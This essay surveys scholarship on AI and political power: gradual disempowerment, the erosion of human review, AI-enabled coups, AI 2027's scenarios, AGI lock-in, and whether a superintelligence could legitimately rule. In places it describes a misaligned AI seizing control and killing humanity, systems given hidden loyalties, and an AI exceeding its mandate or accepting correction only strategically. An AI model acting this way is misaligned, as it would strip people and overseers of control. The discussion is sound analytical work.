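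A similar argument applies to culture. Ideas used to spread only through people, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea no longer needs a healthy human community to survive. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models then readily behaved in similar ways. This is weaker evidence than oil states provide, because people did most of the spreading and the harm was small.

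### How losses in one area weaken the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between institutions can transmit harm as easily as they correct it. Voters could make the government tax AI companies, for example, and the government could protect people from AI-made propaganda. But companies can also use their money to influence both laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades.

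Correcting a problem in one area can also create one in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but it leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If ministers later restrict protest, people have less power to resist by withholding taxes or labor, and they risk losing their payments if they try. Regulating propaganda carries a similar risk, because it gives ministers power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct control over ministers would reduce that risk but would make it easier to steer the state by manipulating voters.

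Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring gradual disempowerment, for example by counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make or tracking how complicated legislation becomes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing income from AI, speeding up democratic procedures and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces profit, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that holds back alone may become poorer and weaker than its rivals. They think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment.

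A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines this account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual scenarios depend on the assumption, stated or not, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could cause unrest that halts the construction of data centers, or a government that has lost its expertise could fail to keep the power supply running. Either event might interrupt the process while people still had enough influence to change course. Such interruptions become less likely as AI systems take over the building and repair work.

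### Why overruling a good system becomes hard to defend

A hypothetical example shows how an office could give up human review for sensible reasons. A benefits office uses an AI system that gets 2 of every 100 cases wrong. An official reviews every case. She catches 60 percent of the system's errors but wrongly overturns 10 percent of its correct decisions. The table compares this system with an older one that got 20 of every 100 cases wrong, reviewed by the same official.

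| Out of 100 cases | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 20 | 2 |
| Errors that the official corrects | 12 | 1.2 |
| Correct decisions that she wrongly overturns | 8 | 9.8 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 16 | 10.6 |

Her review reduced the older system's errors but increases the newer system's errors fivefold, although she is as good at her job as before. If *e* is the share of cases that the system gets wrong, review reduces errors only when the share of cases she corrects, 0.6 × *e*, is greater than the share she wrongly overturns, 0.1 × (1 − *e*), so *e* must be above one seventh, or about 14 percent. To improve on the newer system while catching errors at her present rate, she would have to wrongly overturn fewer than about 1 in 82 of its correct decisions.

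An auditor who checked only the cases in which she overruled the system would find she was wrong in about nine out of ten. Her managers would have good reason to tell her to overrule it less often, and eventually to stop paying for the review. She might keep the legal right to overrule the system, but each time she used it she would have to explain why this case was among the one in ten she gets right. Experiments on human review suggest that real reviewers face the same problem whenever a system is more accurate than they are.

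The calculation counts every error equally. The review may still be worth having if the errors she catches would leave families without income, while those she introduces are small and easy to appeal. With these numbers, it would reduce total harm only if an error she catches does more than about eight times as much harm as one she causes. The office could also have her send doubtful cases to a second reviewer instead of overturning them herself.

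The calculation also assumes that someone knows which decisions are wrong. In practice, the office might measure errors by counting successful appeals. A system that became good at writing refusals people do not appeal would then appear to make fewer errors, whether or not its decisions had improved. The gap Christiano describes between the measured goal and the intended one would then help to justify removing the person who might have noticed it.

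### Losing the people who could take over

A government that saw this happening might still fail to act. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, explains this through policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises before slow and hidden risks. The paper is set around 2049 and describes three mechanisms that strengthen one another:

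- **Salience capture.** AI systems choose and amplify the information that holds people's attention. Dramatic problems come to seem more urgent than serious but slow ones, and governments spend money accordingly.
- **Capacity cascade.** Each crisis pulls analysts and funds away from prevention. Experts whose long-term work is constantly interrupted leave. Beyond some point, no agency will pay to rebuild expertise that an AI system seems to supply more cheaply.
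- **Value lock-in.** The systems go on applying the values that someone specified years earlier. By the time public opinion has changed, the institutions in which people would have argued for an update have withered.

The official in the benefits office could lose her skills in this way. If she handled fewer cases herself and eventually caught only 30 percent of the system's errors, the total after review would rise from 10.6 to 11.2. The extra harm would be slight, but her managers would have another reason to end the review, and the office would have one fewer person who could run it without the system.

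Sahoo also simulated the process. Without safeguards, human capacity fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. With common remedies, such as procedures for contesting decisions, it took 25 to 35 years. These numbers come from a mathematical model, not observations of any government, so they illustrate how the mechanisms could interact and should not be read as a forecast. The claim about lost expertise is easier to test, because an agency can find out how many of its staff could still do the work if the AI system were switched off.

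The remedies in the paper are deliberately inefficient. The constitution would protect the budgets of institutions that work on prevention, so that nobody could spend them on the latest crisis. People would have to deliberate about certain major decisions even if an AI system could make them faster, because deliberation is a skill that declines without practice. Limits on corporate political spending and on the movement of capital would help stop trouble in one area from spreading to another. A water board could apply the same idea on a small scale by having its engineers allocate the supply by hand every few years. The allocation would probably be slightly worse in those years, but the board would keep engineers who know how to do the work.

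### Seizure of power by a few people

Everyone who has seized a state so far has needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out instructions, and enough workers to keep turning up. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the protection that this need for cooperation provides. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and advisers, a small group may be able to seize power without anyone else's cooperation.

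They describe three conditions that would make this more likely. A head of state or of a company might deploy AI systems that are loyal to that person rather than to the law or the institution. Someone who helps build the systems might give them a hidden loyalty, which could pass to later systems that the first ones help develop. Or a small group might have sole access to systems far stronger than anyone else's. To prevent this, they recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone take power illegitimately. They also call for independent audits for hidden loyalties, and for several bodies to have access to the strongest systems so that each can check the others.

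After such a coup, people would still rule, but very few of them. Better alignment in the narrow sense of obedience would not help, because the plotters would need a system that carried out their wishes. The gradual changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe also increase the danger. Even if a country automates its police and army only to save money, it removes the people who could have refused to take part in a coup.

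Suppliers might gain similar power without planning to. The Centre for Future Generations' scenario set *Advanced AI possible futures* warns that power may concentrate among those who control the AI supply chain, such as model developers and chip suppliers. A ministry that ran on one company's model would depend on that company's decisions, as Victor Miller's plan for Cheyenne depended on his OpenAI account.

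The argument about coups is persuasive for a state whose security forces are mostly automated. It applies much less to today's states, whose armies and ministries still depend on large numbers of people. It is therefore mainly useful for deciding which safeguards to build in before automation goes further.

### Who rules in the two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, combines an AI takeover with a concentration of human power. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems speed up the company's research until they far surpass people. The authors wrote two endings and said they were trying to predict events, not recommend them.

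In the "race" ending, development continues at full speed and a misaligned system ends up in control. It builds up industry and robots while it still needs people. Once it has enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon and starts to colonize space. This follows the same logic as the argument about coups, since the system needs people only until machines can replace their labor.

In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain discovers that its best model is misaligned and shuts it down. The American government combines the leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to systems whose reasoning people can read, which lets them catch misalignment as it appears, and they eventually build an aligned superintelligence. It serves a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials, who thereby hold power over the future of humanity. Nobody elected the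 committee to hold that power, and everyone outside it depends on its goodwill, even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved.

Kokotajlo's record gives some reason to take the technical half of the scenario more seriously than the political half. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026. According to his critics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, its predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he acknowledged.

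The story's assumption that OpenBrain has a commanding lead is already out of date. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* noted that several companies were competing for first place by the start of 2026. The project, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors run, therefore wrote a new scenario in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. Close rivals make it harder for a single committee to control everything, and for any one company to stop and fix a misaligned model, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending.

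### Why AGI could make an order permanent

Human rulers die, their successors change policy, officials disobey, and rivals overthrow governments. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would let an institution overcome all of these sources of instability. They define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-term futures remain possible. They claim that institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument assumes AI systems that can do everything a person can, at least as well and as cheaply, but it does not require superintelligence.

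An institution would first have to preserve its values accurately. Constitutions and scriptures are short, and later readers disagree about what they mean. An AI system that embodied the founders' values could answer questions about situations the founders never imagined. Error-correcting codes, which store data with enough redundancy to repair damage, could keep the system's files unchanged almost indefinitely, and storing copies in many places would protect them from local disasters.

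The system would also have to keep acting on those values. Staff who learn from experience may change their minds, and AI systems might do the same. To guard against this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also ask many copies with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. If each copy independently had a 10 percent chance of drifting to the wrong answer, a majority of 11 copies would be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But copies of a single system are likely to share flaws, and the calculation fails if they do, because they would all go wrong together.

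Finally, the institution would have to withstand opposition. The paper assumes that it begins with uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's major powers set it up together. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumber any opponents, and monitor everyone closely enough to prevent a rival from emerging. This would be a form of Bostrom's singleton that does not deteriorate over time.

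The paper argues that this is feasible but leaves open how likely it is. Nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably, it acknowledges, and failing to solve this could leave misaligned AI systems in charge rather than lead to a return to ordinary politics. It adds that people who want liberal democracy to last would need some stability, but the same methods would preserve a cruel or mistaken order just as well. A cautious institution might even ban philosophical inquiry to keep its AI systems from encountering arguments that could change their values.

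Forethought's argument makes the other scenarios more serious. A coup or a slow loss of control would be a disaster even if people could later take power back. But if AGI makes lock-in possible, whoever holds power when the technology matures, whether a committee, a dictator or a misaligned system, might keep it permanently.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the assumptions behind most of these scenarios. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly, but over decades. Their newsletter of the same name restated the argument in September 2025. In their view, AI brings benefits and causes harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Many steps separate development from deployment, and individuals, companies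 and governments can intervene at each one.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide presentation for the World Bank, divides the path from AI research to adoption into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the products, and finally organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is often the slowest. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernize it are obvious.

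The essay's best evidence is about high-stakes decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals would behave, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is safety, since it is hard to know how a complicated model will behave outside its tests. A tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. On this view, benefits offices and courts will not quickly hand their decisions to the newest model, and the law can slow the change further.

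The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy prediction tools, but one survey found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. In another survey, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The paper treats adoption in AI laboratories, governments and armed forces as most important. Laboratories face few regulations and know the technology well, so they could use AI to speed up AI research, and the resulting systems could help overcome obstacles to adoption elsewhere.

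Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such surveys count anyone who has tried a tool. The original essay had cited a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from the year before. These numbers are old now, but the distinction still matters for judging how much authority AI systems have, because a doctor who dictates notes to a machine has not let it make a decision.

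Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection matters here because the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could still happen if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will take decades, although *AI 2027* would then be wrong. The two sides disagree about whether people will use their opportunities to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor see many points at which institutions can refuse to give AI more control, while Kulveit and colleagues think that competitors at each of those points gain by giving it more.

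The evidence from 2026 differs sharply between the wider economy and the AI companies. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had risen only 2.1 percent in a year, near the bottom of its recent range. If AI were already doing a large part of the economy's work, productivity would probably be growing faster. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

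Adoption inside AI laboratories has been very fast. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The AI Futures Project had predicted such fast adoption in the organizations with the fewest obstacles. The increase is also relevant to the thesis of Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that it was more likely to be wrong if AI came to improve itself repeatedly. They still expected that obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation and the need for real-world experiments, would keep self-improvement from producing superintelligence.

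Slow adoption protects less well against a coup than against drift. In the same May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that someone who wants to misuse AI need not wait for organizations to adapt to it. They were discussing dangers such as cyberattacks, but a small group with exclusive access to a powerful system could also act without waiting. For misuse they recommend resilience, meaning defenses spread across society so that no single failure is disastrous. They oppose most extraordinary measures, including emergency declarations that bypass normal lawmaking. Such declarations would also give more power to the few officials who control a government's AI systems, who are among the people Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want others to be able to check.

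## Whether rule by a superintelligence could be legitimate

In most of these scenarios, people lose because whoever holds power, whether a committee, a dictator or a machine, has no need to care about them. A harder case is an aligned superintelligence that does care about people, and under whose rule they live longer, safer and richer lives than under any earlier government. Byerley and Calvin disagree about such an arrangement in Asimov's story, and political philosophers have debated similar forms of rule since Plato proposed that philosophers should be kings.

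In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) distinguishes both authority and legitimacy from power. A state has authority if its commands give people a duty to obey. It has legitimacy if it is morally permitted to issue and enforce those commands because of how it arrived at them. A state could jail everyone who refuses to pay a tax and still have neither. A superintelligence with enough robots would have power in any case, so the dispute is about whether people would have a duty to obey it and whether it would wrong them by enforcing its commands.

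### The argument from better results

The strongest case for rule by a superintelligence treats authority as a service. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", has two main conditions. A person must act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority's directives than by following her own judgment. Getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding for oneself, which would normally exclude choices such as whom to marry.

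Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, shows the appeal of this idea with an example. A man has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board cannot carry out the treatment himself but can tell another passenger what to do. She has a duty to try to save the man, and the best way to do that is to follow the doctor's orders. She ought to do what the doctor says because he says it, although nobody elected him.

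In a dry year, every farmer in a river basin is in roughly the passenger's position. Each has a duty not to take water that others need more, but none can work out how much that is. If a superintelligence can work this out, it seems to meet Raz's conditions for authority over how much they pump. Those conditions do not require elections, consent, or that farmers understand the calculation. Scott Alexander's view of the state as a service provider, which became part of the dispute of late 2026, starts from a similar premise.

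The conditions also limit the argument, because they apply separately to each person and subject. A hydrologist whose judgment about the river is as good as the system's gains nothing by obeying it, and a system with authority over water may have none over schools. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, makes the more basic objection that democratic decisions can give people moral reasons to comply that do not depend entirely on how sound the decisions are, and that the service conception cannot explain those reasons.

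The American political philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that the incompetence of voters justifies restricting political participation. He made the case earlier in an article that the economist Bryan Caplan recommended in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. "Epistocracy" means rule by those who know best. Brennan holds that keeping uninformed and irrational people from voting would at least be less unjust than universal suffrage. He compares voters to jurors, since both have power over other people. A defendant can complain if the jury ignored the evidence, and citizens can complain if the electorate did.

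Brennan's argument gives a reason to deny power to the incompetent, which is easier to defend than a claim that the most competent have a right to it. But it does not lead directly to rule by a machine. A competence requirement works like a driving test, which a good driver passes even if someone else drives better. If an informed electorate or a well-run water board meets the standard, the existence of a superintelligence does not disqualify it. The argument would support machine rule only if every human governing body fell short of the standard, or if the standard rose with the ability of the best available ruler.

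### An expert is not automatically a boss

The American political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a class with superior knowledge "guardianship." As Rost summarizes *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than people can realistically have, and that no identifiable group had ever shown the necessary competence. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, but its virtue would have to come from alignment, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. A reliably aligned system would answer much of Dahl's objection. Hélène Landemore defends democracy by arguing that varied groups who deliberate together outperform individual experts, but Rost notes that this may not hold when the expert is a different kind of mind.

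Estlund grants the defenders of expert rule more than Dahl does. He accepts that political decisions can be better or worse and that certain people are better at telling which is which, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule. He calls inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens never consented to the government they live under.

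Estlund's clearest example is religion. If one religion were true and knowledge conferred authority, its followers would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who honestly doubt them. He thinks such doubts defeat the claim to rule even when they are mistaken, because a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. The belief that one's own race should rule others, for example, does not qualify. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he applied this requirement to the idea of giving economists or college graduates extra votes. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups know best, and he considered that enough to reject the proposal.

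Caplan, his opponent in that debate, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us", and that the requirement of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that Estlund's requirement does not rule out every form of expert rule, but he offers a more modest reason to doubt that expertise warrants power. The way a society decides may affect which options are open to it, so a second-best choice from a good set can be better than the best choice from a poor one. For example, if farmers conserve more water under a plan they voted for, their own slightly worse plan may save more than a machine's perfect one.

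Estlund thinks that results matter too. If fairness were all that mattered, he points out, a society could replace elections with coin flips, which give everyone equal influence because no one has any. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts. A democratic law can bind in the same way if the procedure that produced it does better than chance and is the most accurate of those acceptable to all qualified points of view. A more accurate procedure would not give laws this authority if it were unacceptable to some of those points of view.

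Estlund uses an example to explain why people who never consented must still obey. If you owe a friend a great deal of help and he needs you now to clean a garage, you would be wrong to refuse to work under his direction, and refusing wrongly does not free you from the duty. Estlund thinks citizens would likewise be wrong to refuse consent to a decent democracy.

This theory gives a less certain answer about rule by a superintelligence than its slogan suggests. Estlund only conjectures that, for any undemocratic arrangement, someone with a qualified point of view could still doubt that it would serve justice better. If a machine's record were so good that only an unreasonable person could doubt its judgment, his reasoning implies that people might be wrong to refuse their consent. He also argues that ranking some citizens as wiser than others is offensive, but rule by a machine wiser than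 everyone would not require such a ranking. His objection therefore depends more on what people can reasonably doubt about their rulers than on the rulers' failings. Enough correct forecasts might remove doubts about the machine's facts, but doubts about its values would probably last longer, because two people who accept the same forecast can still disagree about whether to save the orchards or the fish.

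Viehoff bases a separate objection on that difference, and it doesn't depend on any rule about which points of view count. If an expert's authority rests on making up for other people's errors, those people must be able to tell who the expert is. Suppose a farmer judges correctly 70 percent of the time what she owes the rest of the basin, and a true expert does so 90 percent of the time. If false experts were always wrong, she would gain by obeying only if she picked the true expert more than 78 percent of the time. Viehoff concludes that she must usually be quite a bit better at recognizing experts than at judging the question herself, although the requirement is weaker if false experts are sometimes right. If they were right half the time, she would need to pick the true expert in just over half of cases.

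People can recognize a good shoemaker without being able to make shoes, because they can feel whether the shoes fit, but moral judgment has no such separate test. The farmer can assess a system's record on fairness only by her own considered view of fairness, so she will favor a system that broadly agrees with her, and a fisher downstream will favor another. Political authority has to cover most of a community, but Viehoff expects citizens with different moral views to pick different experts. The objection also applies to artificial experts, at least while several companies offer competing systems. If there were only one superintelligence, people would agree on it for lack of an alternative, which would not show that each of them had reason to trust it.

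### Reasons, equality and control

Rost describes three other accounts of legitimacy, each with conditions that even a well-meaning ruler could fail. For John Rawls, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and those who use that power must justify it by "public reason", meaning reasons that citizens can follow. Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano), requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways they can recognize. Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them. This includes a slave whose master never uses that power badly.

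A superintelligence could divide the water fairly and still fail all three. The farmers may be unable to follow its reasons, to see that it gave their interests the same weight as the city's, or to stop it if it changed its decision. These objections apply even if it has none of the selfishness, corruption or ignorance of human rulers. Jürgen Habermas adds the condition that laws must be traceable to discussion among free and equal citizens, and a superintelligence is not a citizen taking part in that discussion.

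Whether a superintelligence could meet Rawls's condition depends on why people cannot follow its reasoning. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to read a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could read all of it and still not understand it. Better tools might fix opacity, but Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways that people can follow. That seems too strong, since a system might find a policy in a way nobody understands and then defend it with an argument that people can assess, just as people can check a proof without knowing how it was found. The argument would have to justify the policy on its own, however, because people could not tell whether it was the system's real reason.

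Someone who cares only about results could accept all this and still object that people might want rulers they can understand and control merely as insurance against bad ones, which they wouldn't need if a ruler were certain to be good. Rost answers that people would have to know that it was good. On Rost's reading, Raz limits the service conception to cases where people can judge an authority's record independently. A superintelligence that governs a society changes the conditions under which anyone would judge it, so people could hardly tell how they would have fared without it. It could also anticipate and influence the measures they use. To choose better measures, people would need to know how well each one captures what they value, and the superintelligence may be the only one able to work that out. A defense based on results therefore requires some of the human oversight that it was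 supposed to make unnecessary.

### Rost's six tests

Rost turns these theories into six tests for any proposal to give an artificial system a governing role. A proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate, although Rost admits that no existing institution passes all six perfectly. Five come from existing work on institutions. The sixth, corrigibility, comes from AI safety research, because people need a technical guarantee that they can dismiss an artificial ruler as well as the legal right to do so. Subsidiarity, one of the other five, is the principle that a higher level of government should act only where lower levels cannot act effectively.

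| Test | What it asks | Existing case | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Why does greater ability give a right to rule, on a theory that can be defended? | COMPAS in the Wisconsin courts | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Are its actions open to view, must it justify them, and can someone penalize it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can human institutions correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
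| Non-domination | Can the people it governs contest and control what it does? | The European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it stay within tasks that lower levels cannot do? | National parliaments in the European Union | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Does the rest of government still work if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

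Rost first tries each test on an existing institution. COMPAS, the sentencing software in the *Loomis* case, poses the milder kind of legitimacy problem, since any statistician could have understood the formula if the company had released it. The court could keep the score advisory because judges can still think for themselves, but Rost doubts that this would work with an adviser far more capable than the judge.

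Central banks do well on accountability. They publish minutes, their heads testify before legislators, and politicians choose their successors. These checks work separately, so a bank whose reasoning is hard to follow must still answer questions and can still get a new governor. Legislators with a few economists on their staff can tell whether inflation is on target.

Rost draws on the Roman Republic to discuss corrigibility. In emergencies, the Republic gave one man full power for at most six months to protect the constitution, but did not let him change it. Cincinnatus, appointed dictator in 458 BC, won his war and resigned after sixteen days. The arrangement depended on the dictator not being much stronger than everyone else and having to live among his fellow citizens afterward. Where such conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to last, as they often did in the twentieth century.

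The two European cases are less reassuring. Nobody directly elects the European Commission. Governments, the European Parliament and courts can check it, but some scholars think citizens still lack an effective way to oppose its policies. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law deals with a matter better left to national or local government. If objections representing a third of the parliaments' votes arrive within eight weeks, the Commission must review the proposal, but it may keep it. Twelve parliaments objected in this way in 2012 to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the text, but said it did so because the member governments did not support it. Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis shows how hard it is to add resilience later. The reforms added layers of supervision but gave the new Financial Stability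 Board no power to enforce anything.

Rost then applies the tests to an imagined superintelligence with a much smaller role than Yudkowsky's Sysop or Goertzel's Nanny. A constitution limits it to a set task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. National, regional and local governments keep all other powers. People can suspend, replace or abolish it, and they must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that it is aligned at least enough to try to do its job. The case therefore gives machine rule nearly every legal and technical advantage, but people still cannot match the superintelligence's abilities.

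The system still fails four tests for reasons that would remain however engineers built it. It also fails the tests of accountability and corrigibility, but Rost calls these failures contingent because research might solve them. Accountability would require people to understand the system's reasoning well enough to question it, and corrigibility would require the system to accept limits it could overcome. A system might even accept correction because it had concluded that it governs better when people trust it.

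If people cannot evaluate a superintelligence independently, its rule fails the tests of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all at once. People would need that ability to follits reasons, question it and contest its decisions. With a central bank, by contrast, the other checks can still work when one is weak.

### What better design could repair

Rost thinks institutional design might repair the failures of subsidiarity and resilience, because constitutions have long dealt with officials who expand their powers and with systems that depend too much on one part. The AI system's limited mandate could grow in several ways. A legislature that sees it manage treaties well might vote to give it control of water, then energy, with a proper majority each time. To guard against this, Rost suggests a constitution that is hard to amend. The system might also act outside its mandate in a pandemic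 and receive approval afterward because it saved lives. Rost's suggested safeguard is a set of emergency procedures agreed in advance. Or the system might be unable to enforce a fishing treaty without also regulating ports, since problems cross legal boundaries. For such cases, Rost suggests that independent judges decide where the mandate ends.

A single system is also a single point of failure, so Rost suggests several superintelligences with different aims that check one another. If one failed, the others could carry on or raise the alarm.

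Both repairs may require more of the missing ability than Rost allows. A judge who must decide whether port rules are necessary to protect fish would have to assess an argument from the system that wants to write them. If two superintelligences disagree about whether the rules are necessary, people usefully learn that at least one is wrong, but they still have to choose between them. Simple limits, such as an expiry date or a ban on making rules about a whole subject, would work better because a court can apply them without understanding the system's case for an exception. Legal proposals for less capable systems already include statutory limits and review.

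Rost thinks new theory is needed because existing theories of legitimacy and non-domination do not settle whether a superintelligence could rule legitimately. An engineer or a lawyer could improve an institution that gives citizens poor reasons. But Rawls assumed that citizens could understand reasons if officials offered them honestly, and he did not say what would count as a justification if they could not. The usual republican remedy for domination is reform, such as replacing officials or narrowing their powers, but this would not remove domination that comes from the gap in ability between a superintelligence and the people it rules. To justify such rule, a theory would need a different basis for legitimacy, perhaps results alone, and would have to explain how fixed constraints could prevent arbitrary interference when people cannot contest it.

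Critics could object that Rost chose tests which a superintelligence must fail by definition. If a ruler must be understandable and contestable, and a superintelligence is something people cannot understand or contest, the conclusion needed no analysis. Rost replies that not everything fails the tests, since central banks largely pass and sentencing software only partly fails. That shows that the tests are reasonable for human institutions, but not that they are fair to a machine. Rost's better reply is to accept that the tests carry democratic and republican commitments and to ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies in the proposal or in a theory that never had to consider such a ruler. If greater transparency turned out to be enough, for instance, the legitimacy failure would become a technical problem.

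### Children, courts and expert agencies

Rost argues that all these theories assume a rough "cognitive comparability" between those who govern and those who are governed. Nobody had to state the assumption because it had always held. Families seem to be an exception, since parents have authority over a three-year-old who cannot follow their reasons, judge their record or remove them. Viehoff uses parents to show that someone can benefit from an expert's authority without knowing that it rests on expertise, since a child obeys them because they are parents.

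Parental authority is only a partial exception, because other adults watch the parents. A teacher can report a bruise, and a court can move the child to another home. Most children also grow up able to judge how their parents treated them, and the parents know this. Some adults with severe cognitive disabilities have guardians for life, so authority can be legitimate even if the person under it never becomes able to judge it. But a judge whose abilities match the guardian's can usually review the arrangement. In each case, a third party can understand what the parent or guardian is doing and act as a check. A superintelligence that governed all of humanity would have no such third party, unless other AI systems filled the role.

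Expert agencies also depend on outsiders who can check their work. Few voters could follow a central bank's model of inflation or a regulator's analysis of a reactor, but they lack the training rather than the capacity, and other people have that training. Economists at universities, in banks and on legislative staffs can find mistakes in the central bank's model and explain them in a newspaper. Rost makes the same point about a judge's 200-page opinion, which is hard to read but accessible to anyone willing to put in the work.

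The claim that government presupposes parity between ruler and ruled is therefore too broad. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that people accept rule by those far more able than themselves when someone as able as the rulers can check them on the people's behalf. If so, Rost's idea of having several superintelligences matters for more than resilience, because one of them might act for citizens as a court acts for a child. But that arrangement would also leave citizens with the status of children. Pettit and Christiano are concerned with what adults may demand as equals, which even a good guardian does not provide.

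Fiduciary theory is meant to avoid the comparison with childhood. Evan Fox-Decent bases the state's authority on its duty to act in its people's interest, much as a trustee must manage money for a beneficiary. People need not have chosen the trustee, so the theory allows for rule by a machine more readily than most. Even so, they must be able to end the arrangement and judge whether the trustee has served them. Rost concludes that this theory is the most favorable to a superintelligence, but is also weakened the most by a large gap in ability between the ruler and the people.

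### Acting under a mandate and setting the aims

Erman and Furendal (2023) argue in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction* that an AI system's rule would not always be legitimate, even if citizens voted to give it power. They distinguish the governance of AI, such as a law that regulates developers, from governance by AI, such as a welfare office that uses software to decide claims. For both, they ask whether a chain of legitimacy connects the decision to the people it affects.

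In this chain, citizens directly empower "authorized" bodies, such as parliaments, which set a society's aims and pass limited powers to "mandated" bodies, such as a benefits office. Erman and Furendal see no reason in principle why an AI system could not help a mandated body or perhaps become one. But they find it hard to defend an AI system as an authorized body, even if it made better decisions, because democracy includes the ideal that people take part as equals in making the rules they live under. By this standard, the system in the drought example could legitimately divide water under a statute, but it could not legitimately decide for itself to rank orchards above annual crops, because it would then be setting the aims.

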